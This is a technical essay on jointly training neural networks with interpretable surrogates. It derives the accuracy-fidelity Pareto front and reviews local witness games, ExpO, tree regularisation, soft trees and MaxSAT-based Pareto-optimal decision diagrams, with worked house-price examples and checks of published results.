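In every row, the square roots of the two errors add up to the same number:

√(prediction loss) + √(fidelity gap) = √(linear model's loss)

No pair can do better, because the left-hand side is at least the surrogate's error and no line has a smaller error than the least-squares line. So this equation describes the entire front. The front includes both the equal-weights result and the MGDA result that we found earlier by letting the four prices vary freely.

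Both errors are convex functions of the predictor's outputs, so minimising a weighted sum of them can reach every trade-off on this front, and there are no purely local optima. If a real network gets stuck in a purely local optimum, the cause is how its parameters determine its outputs, not the conflict between accuracy and fidelity.

The first small departure from the linear model improves accuracy the most. With a gap equal to 1% of the linear model's loss, the predictor's loss can be 19% lower and its typical error 10% lower. But with a gap of 0.01%, its typical error can be only 1% lower.

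The solution also suggests a simpler method. The agency could fit a line to the true prices, then train a network in the ordinary way on a blend of the true prices and the line's predictions. With the line held fixed, this is the same problem as joint training with a fixed weight. A network of limited size might do slightly better if the line were trained too, but the agency would have a strong baseline without MGDA.

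### Noise on new data

The blend above uses each house's true price, which the agency doesn't have for a house that it has yet to value. On new data, a network can learn only the predictable part of the price, meaning the average for houses with the same description. The rest is noise. If C is the linear model's loss minus the variance of the noise, the best results become:

prediction loss = noise variance + (1 − w)² × C

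fidelity gap = w² × C

The network therefore gains less from the same gap when there is noise. Suppose the linear model's loss is 1 and the gap is 0.01. Without noise, the network's loss could be as low as 0.81. If noise makes up half of the linear model's loss, the lowest possible value is about 0.87.

The 2023 housing results follow these formulas surprisingly well once the weight on the loss is adjusted. For regression, Charalampakos and Koutsopoulos trained with the logarithm of the hyperbolic cosine of the error, which is about half the squared error when errors are small. A nominal weight of w therefore acts like a weight of w/(2 − w). Setting C to 0.22 matches the gaps well. Subtracting this from the linear model's error of 0.410 leaves 0.19 for noise and anything else the network could not learn.

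| Nominal weight | Effective weight | Gap: formula | Gap: reported | Error: formula | Error: reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | 0.387 | 0.403 |
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.339 | 0.381 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.024 | 0.025 | 0.288 | 0.307 |
| 0.7 | 0.54 | 0.064 | 0.056 | 0.237 | 0.262 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.147 | 0.152 | 0.197 | 0.204 |

The reported errors are all slightly higher than the formula's, as we would expect from networks that fall a little short of the best possible result. With a C of 0.125, the formula also matches the gaps on the car data to within 0.003 at every weight. At a weight of 0.9, however, it predicts an error of 0.055, while the network's error was 0.105. With only 398 cars, the network probably learned departures from the line that did not carry over to new cars.

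### A housing result that is too good

MGDA's housing result in the 2025 study is inconsistent with the error of 0.43 that Charalampakos and colleagues give for a linear model trained directly on the prices. The network's error was 0.27 and the gap was 0.014, so the surrogate's own error can be at most (0.520 + 0.118)², or about 0.407. Rounding could raise this limit only to about 0.416, and averaging over several runs does not explain the discrepancy, because the same limit applies to the averages.

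One explanation is that the surrogate predicted prices better than the linear model, even though it was trained only to match the network's outputs. This could happen if the linear model was poorly trained, or if a few unusual districts distorted it. The 2023 linear model had a lower error, 0.410, which is within the range that rounding allows. But with that error, MGDA's network would have to lie almost exactly on the noise-free front, and house prices are noisy. Using the values of C and noise from the 2023 results, we would expect the lowest error at a gap of 0.014 to be about 0.31.

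The other explanation is that a printed figure is wrong. The same study's equal-weights result, an error of 0.30 and a gap of 0.03, is close to the 0.288 and 0.024 that the formulas give if the training loss was the same as in 2023. MGDA's figures are therefore the ones that don't fit, and there is less reason to suspect that the fixed-weight networks were badly trained. The surrogate's own error against the true prices would show which explanation is right. On the Power dataset, the other regression problem in that study, MGDA's figures are within the limit only after allowing for rounding.

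### A tiny gap can come from squeezed outputs

MGDA's result on the Adult dataset is puzzling for a different reason. The gap was 0.000012, so if the outputs are probabilities, the network and its linear surrogate typically differed by about a third of a percentage point. Yet the network's F₁ score was 0.77 and the linear model's was 0.72. The Magic results are similar, with a gap of 0.00003 and F₁ scores of 0.82 for the network and 0.78 for the linear model.

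The network may have become almost linear. The surrogate would then put nearly everyone in the same class as the network, and its F₁ score would also be about 0.77, so there would be little reason to use the network. A linear formula fitted to the network would also classify people better than one trained on the true answers. This is possible because F₁ depends on where the cut-off between the classes falls, and neither model was trained to maximise it.

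Alternatively, training may have squeezed the network's outputs into a narrow range. Suppose we move every output of both models 99% of the way towards 0.5, so that 0.9 becomes 0.504 and 0.2 becomes 0.497. Everyone stays in the same class, so F₁ does not change, but the gap becomes ten thousand times smaller. The ordinary network's gap of 0.08 would fall to 0.000008, lower than MGDA's, although the surrogate would follow the network no better than before.

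Squeezing would show up in the prediction loss. Cross-entropy would be about 0.69 for the squeezed network, while a model that gave everyone the same 24% chance of a high income, roughly the true share, would score 0.55. Training would therefore have had to give the prediction loss very little weight. MGDA can do this when the gap's gradient is small, as it is when a new network gives nearly the same output for everyone. In regression, squeezing would spoil the predictions themselves, so it cannot explain the housing result.

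Burger calls mean squared disagreement a loss rather than a skill score, because it involves no comparison with a reference predictor. R² includes a comparison with a constant prediction, and squeezing leaves it unchanged. The R² between the two models, or the variance of the network's outputs, would therefore distinguish a nearly linear network from a squeezed one. The network's cross-entropy and the surrogate's F₁ score would help confirm the answer. The gap may also be a misprint, as the impossible spreads already suggest.

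With fixed weights, the outputs on Adult probably became less varied too. Dividing each gap in the 2023 study by 1 − R² gives a rough estimate of their variance. The variance was about 0.077 after ordinary training, 0.076 at a weight of 0.5 and 0.057 at a weight of 0.2. At 0.1 it was about 0.03, though rounding allows anything from 0.014 to 0.06. Squeezing is not needed to explain these results, because the linear surrogate of the ordinary network had a variance of about 0.044, so a network that simply became linear would lose a similar amount of variation.

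### Rudin's argument against the complex model

If a surrogate is nearly as accurate as the network, why keep the network? In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that a second model that explained a black box with complete faithfulness would equal the original, making the original unnecessary, and that a less faithful one is wrong some of the time. An explanation that agrees with the black box in 90% of cases misdescribes the other 10%, and users can't tell which cases those are.

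The error limit extends the first half of this argument to nearly faithful explanations. The 2023 housing network with a gap of 0.0006 had a typical error less than 1% below the linear model's. With a gap of 0.025, the typical error was 13% lower, but the surrogate typically differed from the network by 0.16, on a scale where prices have a standard deviation of 1. Joint training lets the agency choose a point between these extremes, but it cannot combine the network's full accuracy with a nearly perfect surrogate unless a readable model could have matched the network anyway.

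Rudin thinks a readable model can often match a black box's accuracy, at least on tables of data. For example, COMPAS uses more than 130 factors to predict reoffending, but three rules based on age and the number of past crimes are just as accurate. She also argues that a black box with an explanation is harder to troubleshoot, because either the black box or the explanation could be wrong. This applies to joint training too, since the network still makes the decisions.

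Rudin also objects that a surrogate may reach the same answers as the model in a different way, which no measure of the gap can detect. For example, it might use race to reproduce a reoffending score that uses only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. She would call such a surrogate a "summary of predictions" rather than an explanation.

### Can an imperfect explanation be good enough?

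Philosophers have mostly defended imperfect explanations. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, points out that scientists have not traditionally required strict fidelity to the truth, and that they distort their models on purpose. The ideal gas law, for example, ignores the attraction between molecules but still predicts pressure well under ordinary conditions. Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, compares small surrogates, such as short rule lists, with the toy models of natural and social science. Such surrogates can show non-experts which features most affect an opaque model's output, and how.

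Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, add that doctors' explanations often don't match the process that led to their judgements either, and that people rely on them anyway. They cite an experiment in which radiologists working with an AI system identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced the system. In another, explanations helped users predict how a model's output would change with its inputs. But they cite other experiments in which explanations made people more likely to defer to the machine, or made the human and machine together less accurate. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) concludes that people should test such explanations and set clear limits on their use rather than abandon them.

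These replies answer the claim that an imperfect explanation is worthless, but they do not show that the complex model is worth keeping when the explanation is nearly perfect. Unlike a physicist, who cannot replace a gas with the gas law, an estate agency can replace its network with a formula. The case for keeping the network therefore depends on its extra accuracy, some of which joint training gives up to improve the explanation.

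The agency can estimate in advance whether a useful compromise exists from the error of its best readable model and the error it wants from the network. The smallest possible gap between the network and its surrogate is the squared difference between the square roots of these two errors. To match the ordinary 2023 housing network, whose error was 0.237, a network with a linear surrogate would need a gap of at least 0.024. Using the earlier estimate of the noise raises this minimum to about 0.06.

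Some methods avoid approximation altogether. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes surrogates that must give the same answer as the original model for every input of interest. These are exactly as accurate as the original, so they can replace it if they are still simple enough to read. The survey also describes hybrids, which send some inputs to a readable model and the rest to a black box. The readable model predicts directly instead of imitating another model, and only the cases sent to the black box lack an explanation.

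### Black boxes and readable models compared

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tested how much of a black box's accuracy an explanation preserves. They reasoned that an accurate account of how a model uses each feature should contain enough information to reconstruct the model's outputs. They took each feature's effect from the explanation and used the sum as a prediction, fitting only the overall level.

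Selbæk and Hammer applied this to several explanation methods. A partial dependence plot shows a model's average prediction as one feature varies and the others keep their values from the data. SHAP divides each prediction among the features, and LIME fits local formulas. The black boxes were neural networks, support vector machines and two kinds of tree ensemble, trained on 13 real datasets. To check that the score depended on the content of an explanation, they shuffled the values within each curve. For partial dependence, the R² between the rebuilt and original predictions fell from 0.70 to −0.65, which is much worse than always predicting the average.

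They then compared the rebuilt predictors with models trained directly on the true outcomes. For the datasets with two classes, they used the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 for random guessing).

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black boxes, average of the four kinds | 0.917 |
| Additive model, one curve per feature | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
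| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.890 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

Selbæk and Hammer say that their results "lean the other way" from Rudin's claim but do not settle it. The readable additive model was less accurate than the black boxes, and the SHAP explanations conveyed almost as much about the outcomes as that model did. They argue that people can use a black box with explanations to keep the accuracy and lose little of what the additive model would have shown them.

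But their own theory also supports part of Rudin's case. They prove that the sum of the partial dependence curves is the best additive summary of a model when the features are independent. This summary misses interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another, as when a garden adds more to the price of a house in a city than in a village. They note that explaining a black box additively loses the same information as fitting an additive model in its place. The black box still uses the interactions to predict, so its extra 0.017 of AUC comes largely from behaviour that the explanations leave out.

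The comparison also includes only one flexible readable model, an additive model that cannot represent interactions. It already achieves half of the black boxes' lead over the linear model, and a readable model with some interactions might achieve more. Examples include a small decision tree, a rule list, and an additive model with a few terms for pairs of features.

Rudin objects to comparisons on fixed datasets. In her work on New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm made a difference of at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained much more by interpreting the models, finding errors in the data and false assumptions about how it arose, and then reprocessing it. An experiment that trains every model once on the same data cannot measure this benefit.

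## What if the surrogate is local, or is a decision tree?

Matching a single linear formula across all the data limits the network's accuracy to roughly that of the best such formula. Local surrogates relax this limit, which was derived in the previous section. It still holds within each neighbourhood, but each neighbourhood can have its own formula, so the network can stay complex overall. The user then gets many small explanations instead of one. A decision tree for the whole network provides a single explanation and can represent jumps that a linear formula misses, but an ordinary tree has no gradient to train with.

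### A game between a network and its witnesses

*Functional Transparency for Structured Data* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2019) describes joint training with local surrogates as a co-operative game. One player, the predictor, can be any kind of network. The others, called witnesses, are simple models such as linear formulas or small trees, one for each training example. Each witness is trained to imitate the predictor on its example and that example's neighbours, while the predictor is trained to be accurate and stay close to the witnesses.

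Suppose the neighbours of a house are the next smaller and next larger ones in our table of four. These are the network's original prices and the best local lines, in tens of thousands of dollars:

| Centre | Neighbourhood | Network | Local line | Mean squared difference | Squared difference at centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House 2 | Houses 1–3 | 21, 31, 35 | 22, 29, 36 | 2 | 4 |
| House 3 | Houses 2–4 | 31, 35, 53 | 28.7, 39.7, 50.7 | 10.9 | 21.8 |

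Houses 1 and 4 have only one neighbour each, so their lines fit exactly.

Lee and colleagues propose three versions of the game. The uniform version minimises the prediction loss subject to a limit on the mean squared difference in every neighbourhood. With a limit of 5, the network would have to change its prices for houses 2–4. The symmetric version instead sums the mean squared differences, multiplies the sum by a penalty weight λ, and adds the result to the prediction loss, so the penalty here is 12.9λ. In the asymmetric version, each witness still fits its whole neighbourhood, but the predictor's penalty counts only the difference at the centre, which makes it 25.8λ. This version is easier to compute because each of the network's outputs has one penalty instead of one for every neighbourhood that contains it.

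The asymmetric version gives the two players different objectives, which is when nesting matters. Lee and colleagues update one player at a time, holding the other fixed. Training therefore aims for an equilibrium, where neither player can improve its own objective by changing alone, rather than the minimum of a single combined objective.

Since the witnesses stay fixed while the predictor changes, they need no gradients and can be ordinary decision trees.

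### How large a neighbourhood has to be

A local line can perfectly fit whatever prices the network predicts for any two houses, so a neighbourhood of two doesn't constrain the network. Lee and colleagues show that a linear witness with d coefficients, including the constant, needs a neighbourhood of at least d + 1 points. The agency's line has two coefficients, a starting price and a price per square metre, so it needs at least three houses.

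A decision tree of depth k has up to 2ᵏ leaves, and each leaf can give a different answer. The tree can therefore match up to 2ᵏ points exactly, so the minimum is 2ᵏ + 1 points. For a tree with two levels of questions, the minimum is five houses.

A neighbourhood of the minimum size can produce a misfit, but it doesn't always. The network's predictions for three houses can happen to lie on a line even if the network is far from linear elsewhere. A smaller neighbourhood can still exert some pressure on the network if the witness cannot fit its points exactly. For example, a linear witness cannot give two houses of the same size different prices.

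Larger neighbourhoods restrict the network more. When Lee and colleagues enlarged the neighbourhoods in an experiment on vibrating machinery, the local surrogates varied less from one moment to the next, but the gap between the surrogates and the network grew, as did the forecasting error.

### What the equilibrium looks like

With squared errors and a predictor that can give each example any output, every equilibrium of the asymmetric game satisfies:

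predictor's output = (true answer + λ × witness's output) / (1 + λ)

This is the same blend as in the whole-data solution, with weight 1/(1 + λ) on the true answer, except that the witness now differs from house to house. For the four houses with λ = 1, houses 1 and 4 keep their true prices of $220,000 and $550,000 at equilibrium because their neighbourhoods are too small to affect them. House 2 moves from its true price of $300,000 to $302,500. House 3 moves most, from $370,000 to $392,500, because its true price is furthest from its local line.

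In the symmetric game, an average over all the witnesses whose neighbourhoods include the house replaces the single witness. In the uniform version, the predictor instead gives the true answer wherever the limit allows, and otherwise the closest permitted value.

The theorem describes the equilibria but does not show that alternating updates reach one. There may also be several equilibria, since a neighbourhood with too few points leaves the witness undetermined. Lee and colleagues suggest ridge regression, which makes each witness unique by adding a small penalty on large coefficients.

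### Toxic molecules and vibrating bearings

Lee and colleagues tested the game on Tox21, a dataset of 7,831 molecules with 12 yes-or-no toxicity labels. The predictor was a network that takes a molecule's graph of atoms and bonds as input. The witnesses were small decision trees that split on whether the molecule contains a particular chemical substructure. The neighbours were similar molecules in the dataset.

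| Measure | No game | Symmetric game | Uniform game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's AUC for toxicity | 0.815 | 0.826 | 0.744 |
| Local trees' AUC for toxicity | 0.818 | 0.824 | 0.742 |
| Agreement across test molecules | 0.922 | 0.967 | 0.959 |
| Agreement within neighbourhoods | 0.735 | 0.759 | 0.764 |

Agreement is the share of molecule pairs that the trees rank in the same order as the network. Lee and colleagues chose a rank-based measure to avoid the squeezing problem from the previous section.

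The symmetric game improved agreement without reducing accuracy. Accuracy rose from 0.815 to 0.826, but this may be due to chance, as the results include no measure of spread. The uniform game was much less accurate because it allowed no exceptions, whereas the symmetric game allowed large differences in a small fraction of neighbourhoods. The trees could also be simpler. When they were three levels shallower, agreement was 0.958 with the game and 0.914 without it.

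The figure of 0.967 is less impressive than it looks because it compares the network with a different tree for each test molecule, nearly 800 in all. To see how the network treats a group of similar molecules, a user has to apply one tree to all of them, and agreement within neighbourhoods rose only from 0.735 to 0.759. About 40% of the molecules also had neighbourhoods of two or fewer molecules. Even a tree with one question can match two molecules exactly if they differ in some substructure, so the game did little or nothing to constrain the network there.

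A single tree trained directly on the labels had an AUC of 0.617, compared with 0.824 for the local trees. But the local trees cannot replace the network, because fitting a tree for each new molecule requires the network's outputs for that molecule and its neighbours. The argument that a nearly perfect surrogate makes the network unnecessary therefore does not apply to local surrogates.

The other main experiment forecast the vibrations of mechanical bearings from four acceleration signals. Each witness was a linear formula that predicts the next reading from the previous two. It has nine coefficients per signal, and most neighbourhoods contained 19 moments, well above the minimum of ten. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Game-Theoretic Interpretability for Temporal Modeling*, report these results for the asymmetric game, with both columns as root-mean-square errors in hundredths:

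| Penalty weight λ | Forecasting error | Gap from witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no game) | 8.14 | 4.20 |
| 0.1 | 8.06 | 4.18 |
| 1 | 8.31 | 3.43 |
| 10 | 9.28 | 1.13 |
| Linear model alone | 9.83 | 0 |

At λ = 1, the network kept 90% of its lead over the linear model, and the gap fell by 18%. At λ = 10, the gap fell by 73%, but the network kept only a third of its lead, so local surrogates do not remove the trade-off. The symmetric game gave almost the same results but trained more slowly, at 14.6 sequences per second instead of 20.6. On share prices, the asymmetric game reduced the gap by 25% and raised the error by only 0.4%.

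### Penalising poor local explanations

Lee and colleagues took each input's neighbours from the data. Plumb and colleagues, in a method called ExpO (explanation-based optimisation), created artificial neighbours by adding random noise to each input, and penalised the local gap. This fidelity penalty needs at least d + 1 points to be above zero, as in the game, because a formula with d coefficients can generally pass through d points. Plumb and colleagues give the minimum as d.

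They trained networks with and without the penalty on seven regression datasets, 20 times each, and explained both with LIME. Each cell shows the result without the penalty, then with it. The targets, such as prices and fuel consumption, are standardised.

| Dataset | Prediction error | Local gap |
|---|---|---|
| Car fuel consumption | 0.14, 0.13 | 0.041, 0.011 |
| Communities | 0.49, 0.46 | 0.110, 0.079 |
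| Housing | 0.14, 0.15 | 0.140, 0.057 |
| Music | 0.72, 0.67 | 0.112, 0.066 |
| Red wine | 0.65, 0.64 | 0.033, 0.0025 |
| Song release years | 0.583, 0.557 | 0.117, 0.029 |

On six datasets, the local gap fell by between 28% and 92%, and accuracy hardly fell. The seventh dataset is almost exactly linear, so its errors were tiny throughout. On a medical dataset, the penalty cut the gap by about 70% and left accuracy at 83%. Ordinary penalties on large parameters had almost no effect on the gap, so the improvement does not come from regularisation in general.

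One reason for the good accuracy is that Plumb and colleagues tried six penalty strengths, all light, and kept the one with the lowest prediction error on held-out data. The results show that local fidelity can improve somewhat without a loss of accuracy, but not how much accuracy would be lost if fidelity improved much further.

ExpO also has a stability penalty for inputs such as images, where a linear effect for each pixel means little. It penalises the network when its output changes between an image and slightly altered copies, which amounts to using a constant as the local surrogate. For handwritten digits, the explanations were saliency maps, which highlight the pixels with most influence on the output. With the penalty, accuracy stayed at 99%, while the measured change in explanations between nearby images fell from 6.94 to 0.0008. The maps also focused more clearly on pen strokes.

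### The ExpO user study

Plumb and colleagues also tested whether people could use the improved explanations. They recruited 60 people online and asked them to raise a model's estimate of a house's price into a target range. Participants could change one feature at a time by a fixed amount, and after each change they saw a new LIME explanation of how much each feature would matter next. They worked on an ordinary network and an ExpO network side by side for five rounds, without knowing which was which. The interface hid the feature names so that nobody could rely on knowledge of house prices.

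After excluding six people who had an extremely long round, Plumb and colleagues found that participants needed 8.00 steps on average with the ExpO network and 11.45 with the ordinary one. Of the 54 participants, 28 found the ExpO network's explanations more useful, 11 preferred the ordinary network's, and 15 had no preference. Some who preferred the ordinary network said it made the target easier to hit. Plumb and colleagues suggest that the ordinary network's less reliable explanations led to unexpected jumps, some of which landed in the right range.

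A simple program that chose its steps from the explanations alone also did better with the ExpO network, so the advantage does not depend on how people read the display. But the task closely matches the training penalty, because both reward a formula that predicts the effect of a small change. Participants did not have to describe the network's general behaviour or apply one house's explanation to another.

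### Do the local explanations add up?

If every local linear surrogate fits perfectly, the network itself may be linear. The neighbourhoods of houses 2 and 3 share two houses, and two points determine a line. If both local lines fit exactly, they must be the same line, and all four houses lie on it. Lee and colleagues note that strict local linearity implies global linearity. A network that remains complex must therefore differ from its surrogate in some neighbourhoods, unless the neighbourhoods barely overlap.

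ExpO's best result may partly reflect this. Plumb and colleagues list LIME's explanations for five red wines. The effect of sulphates varied from 0.13 to 0.38 for the ordinary network, but only from 0.16 to 0.18 for the ExpO network. The effect of alcohol for the ExpO network was 0.30 in all five. The ExpO network's explanations can nearly be combined into one, but apparently because the penalty made the network close to a single linear formula, though five wines are too few to be sure.

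At the other extreme, many networks already have perfect local surrogates. *REALM* (2026) describes how a network of ReLU units, which output either zero or a linear function of their inputs, divides the input space into cells and is exactly linear within each one. A linear surrogate therefore usually has a gap of zero in a small enough neighbourhood, without any joint training. But the number of cells grows rapidly with depth, and almost every input may have its own. A list of thousands of exact formulas would be as hard to read as the network, so *REALM* builds a surrogate for the finished network from fewer linear formulas, using the pattern of active units to decide where each applies.

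The number of inputs each explanation covers therefore matters, as does how closely the explanation fits them. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) add in *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks* that a local explanation leaves people unsure whether it applies to the next case. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that a network with simple local behaviour is not necessarily interpretable itself.

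### Training a network to resemble a small tree

Tree regularisation, which Wu and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Sparsity*, uses one decision tree as the surrogate for the whole network. Joint training with a linear formula fixes the size of the surrogate and reduces the gap between the surrogate and the network. Tree regularisation instead fits a tree closely to the network's yes-or-no answers, however large the tree has to be, and then trains the network so that a smaller tree is enough.

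The measure of size is the average path length, which is the number of questions needed to reach an answer, averaged over the data. If half the houses need one question and half need two, the average path length is 1.5. Wu and colleagues prefer this to the total number of questions in the tree, because a few unusual cases can make a tree large without making it slow to use.

Average path length has no useful gradient, because a tiny change in the network's parameters usually leaves the tree the same but occasionally alters its shape abruptly. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second, smaller network to estimate the path length from all the main network's parameters. They collect training examples by fitting real trees to the main network at different stages of training and to networks with random parameters. The estimate changes smoothly, so gradient descent can reduce it together with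 the prediction loss.

They tested the method on intensive-care patients with sepsis, patients with HIV and recordings of speech. For sepsis, where the tree needed 2 to 10 questions on average, the network's AUC was 0.05 to 0.1 higher than with ordinary penalties on large parameters. The networks usually outperformed stand-alone trees of similar size. But these results measure the network's performance, not that of the tree that people read, and the two disagreed on 7% to 19% of test cases. A hospital could detect these cases by running both models on every patient, but the tree would not explain the network's predictions for them.

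An intensive-care specialist found the tree for predicting mechanical ventilation sensible because its questions were about breathing. The mortality tree looked odd because it gave some young patients without organ failure a high risk of death. This led to ideas about what the data left out, which would have been hard to get from the network's raw parameters. However, the tree's agreement with the network was 81% for in-hospital mortality, so some of the oddities may belong to the tree alone.

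### A separate tree for each region

Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) concede in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* that some tasks may have no accurate network that behaves like a small tree. They therefore divide the inputs into a few regions that people already recognise, such as surgical and non-surgical patients, and use one tree for each. Unlike local surrogates, each tree applies to a clearly defined region, and together the trees describe the network across all inputs.

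The obvious penalty, the sum of the path lengths, tends to reduce an easy region to a trivial rule while a hard one stays complex. Penalising only the region with the longest paths avoids this, but took about nine times as many passes through the data, because two regions kept taking turns as the most complex. Wu and colleagues settled on penalising the few most complex regions together. They compared these options on an artificial problem with five regions and 250 noisy training points:

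| Penalty | Test accuracy | Average path length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 17.9 |
| One tree for everything | 84.5% | 6.3 |
| Five trees, sum of path lengths | 91.7% | 10.1 |
| Five trees, longest paths only | 92.9% | 8.1 |
| Five trees, a few longest | 93.1% | 8.2 |

The method suits this problem because the problem's true structure follows the regions. On six real datasets, the trees agreed with the networks in 88% to 91% of cases. One HIV specialist compared two trees for a high-risk group, one from the regularised network and one trained directly on the same patients. The specialist preferred the tree from the network because it used more genetic information about the virus.

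The regional paper also reports more of the estimator's problems. Wu and colleagues found it very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and repeated runs often ended at different networks. Adding artificial combinations of past parameters to its training data cut its mean squared error from 0.069 to 0.015. In a separate test, removing randomness from the tree-building cut the error from 0.116 to 0.024. Gradient descent uses the estimator's slopes, which may be wrong even when its predictions are accurate. Training also took longer. An ordinary network needed 2.4 seconds per pass through the critical-care data, while retraining five estimators took 40 seconds each time, although they need not be retrained on every pass.

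### Trees that gradient descent can train

A soft decision tree avoids the estimator by replacing each yes-or-no split with a gradual one. Suppose an ordinary tree predicts a price of $400,000 for houses larger than 100 square metres and $250,000 for all others. For a house of 105 square metres, a soft tree might give the first price a weight of 73% and the second 27%, predicting about $360,000. This prediction changes smoothly with the threshold, so the two-level method can use a soft tree as its surrogate.

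Soft trees are harder to read than ordinary ones. With five levels, the output can be a weighted average of 32 leaves, and each split often depends on a mixture of all the features. *Symbolic Branch Networks* (2025) notes that soft trees often lose the exact structure of ordinary trees. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), which uses them as local surrogates of a finished model, argues that soft boundaries do not obscure the rules, since a user can still trace a path from root to leaf. That is reasonable when one path carries nearly all the weight, but near a boundary the path accounts for only part of the output. The paper's method fits an ordinary tree to the neighbourhood and then softens it, which should help keep the rules recognisable.

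*Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* (2026) adds a penalty that pushes each split to depend on a few features, but it keeps the gradual branching.

Matching a tree's outputs can also be hard for the network. Kumar (2026), in *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, measured the complexity of networks with one hidden layer based on how sharply their output bends. For a single input, a ramp that climbs from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.1 has a slope of 10, so the slope changes by 10 at each end and the complexity is 20. Over a width of 0.01, the complexity is 200, and for the vertical jump of an ordinary tree it is infinite. With several inputs, even a soft tree with two or more levels has infinite complexity.

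Kumar also shows that such a network can reproduce a tree's yes-or-no answers exactly with finite complexity, if a cut-off turns the network's output into an answer. This favours comparing answers, as Wu and colleagues do, over a fidelity gap that compares numerical outputs. The theory covers only shallow networks, so the difficulty may be smaller for deep ones. Training a network to resemble a tree may also make it harder to explain with local linear formulas, since Plumb and colleagues point out that LIME explains small trees poorly.

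Two recent methods keep ordinary trees with sharp splits. *Editable XAI* (2026) lets a user edit the tree that explains a network, then retrains the network so that its new tree stays close to the edited one, with heavier penalties for changing rules the user wants to protect. The thesis *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents GradTree, which trains the tree itself. GradTree makes predictions with sharp splits but treats them as gradual when calculating gradients (a straight-through operator). Such a tree could in principle be the surrogate in joint training, which would then need no estimator, and the user would have no soft branches to interpret. However, GradTree's gradients are approximate, so the convergence guarantees for MGDA would not apply.

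## What can be guaranteed when the model stays fixed?

If the complex model stays fixed, a program can prove that a surrogate is the best of its kind, at least on a sample of the model's outputs. This works for small decision trees because only finitely many can be built from a short list of questions. *Synthesizing Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Models* (Torfah, Shah and colleagues, 2021) used this idea to compute the whole Pareto front. The method can be very slow, so Joshi and colleagues settled for locally Pareto-optimal trees, which are easier to check.

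### Three explanations of one model

Torfah and colleagues use the example of an aeroplane that steers along a runway using a camera. A monitoring module decides whether to trust the camera system, based on the time of day, the clouds and the plane's starting position. The module is itself a decision tree, but it has more than 800 nodes, so they treat it as a black box.

Their surrogates are decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that several branches can lead to the same question. These are three of the Pareto-optimal diagrams they found:

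| Questions in the diagram | Correctness | Explainability |
|---|---|---|
| Time of day | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Position, time of day | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Clouds, time of day (twice), position (twice) | 0.94 | 0.71 |

As before, correctness measures agreement with the black box, here on sampled inputs, and explainability favours short diagrams and preferred questions.

According to the second diagram, the camera can be trusted if the plane starts within 0.5 metres of the centre line, or within 2.5 metres of it between 8 am and noon. The third diagram has three more questions but matches the module on only 4% more of the samples.

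### Turning the search into logic

A satisfiability (SAT) solver is a program that takes a formula made of true-or-false variables and either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist. Torfah and colleagues use a variant called weighted maximum satisfiability, or MaxSAT. Its rules are either hard or soft, and each soft rule has a weight. The solver satisfies every hard rule and maximises the total weight of the soft rules it satisfies.

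The hard rules define a valid diagram. For example, each node must contain exactly one question, and each answer must lead to one later node or to a final decision. The soft rules describe what makes a diagram good. One soft rule, with a weight of 1, is that the diagram matches the module on sample 17, and every other sample has a similar rule. Other soft rules favour unused nodes and preferred questions.

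The solver therefore maximises a weighted sum of correctness and explainability, and the result is Pareto-optimal. To find the rest of the front, the program repeats the search with limits on explainability. If the first diagram has an explainability score of 0.89, the program searches separately below and above that value. It keeps a less explainable diagram only if that diagram is more correct than the ones it already has. Each new result divides the remaining range. Explainability scores have only two decimal places, so the process eventually ends.

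These limits let the program reach solutions that no weighted sum can, just as a limit on the fidelity gap selected candidate D in the house example. If several diagrams have the same two scores, the program returns only one of them.

Torfah and colleagues also tested the method on a network that approves loans and one that predicts whether a theorem prover will solve a problem. For the aeroplane, the program explored 25 points and found seven Pareto-optimal diagrams. The median time to find a diagram was under six seconds, but the slowest took more than six minutes. With a larger sample of loans, the slowest took 22 minutes.

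### How many samples are enough?

The solver's proof applies only to the sampled inputs. Extending it to the whole model requires enough samples, and Torfah and colleagues give two standard formulas for the number. N is the number of possible diagrams, ε is the tolerance and δ is the acceptable chance of failure:

samples needed if some diagram matches the model exactly = ln(N/δ) / ε

samples needed otherwise = 2 × ln(2N/δ) / ε²

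With this many samples, the diagram that is most correct on the sample has a true correctness within ε of the best possible, with probability at least 1 − δ.

Torfah and colleagues used the first formula with ε and δ both set to 0.05, which gave 333 samples for the aeroplane. But a diagram that matched the module exactly would have a correctness of 1 on any sample, and the diagram they recommend for accuracy reaches only 0.94. The second formula is therefore the right one to use, and it requires roughly 14,000 samples. The MaxSAT problem grows in proportion to the number of samples, so solving it with that many might take far too long.

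In the loan example, the available questions probably rule out an exact match. In the training data, most people aged 18 to 29 were refused, as were most of those aged 30 to 49 who earned less than $6,000 a month. But the diagrams can divide ages only at 35 and 60. If two applicants aged 25 and 32 both earn $7,000 a month and are otherwise alike, every diagram must give them the same decision, while a network that had learned the rule would refuse only the younger one.

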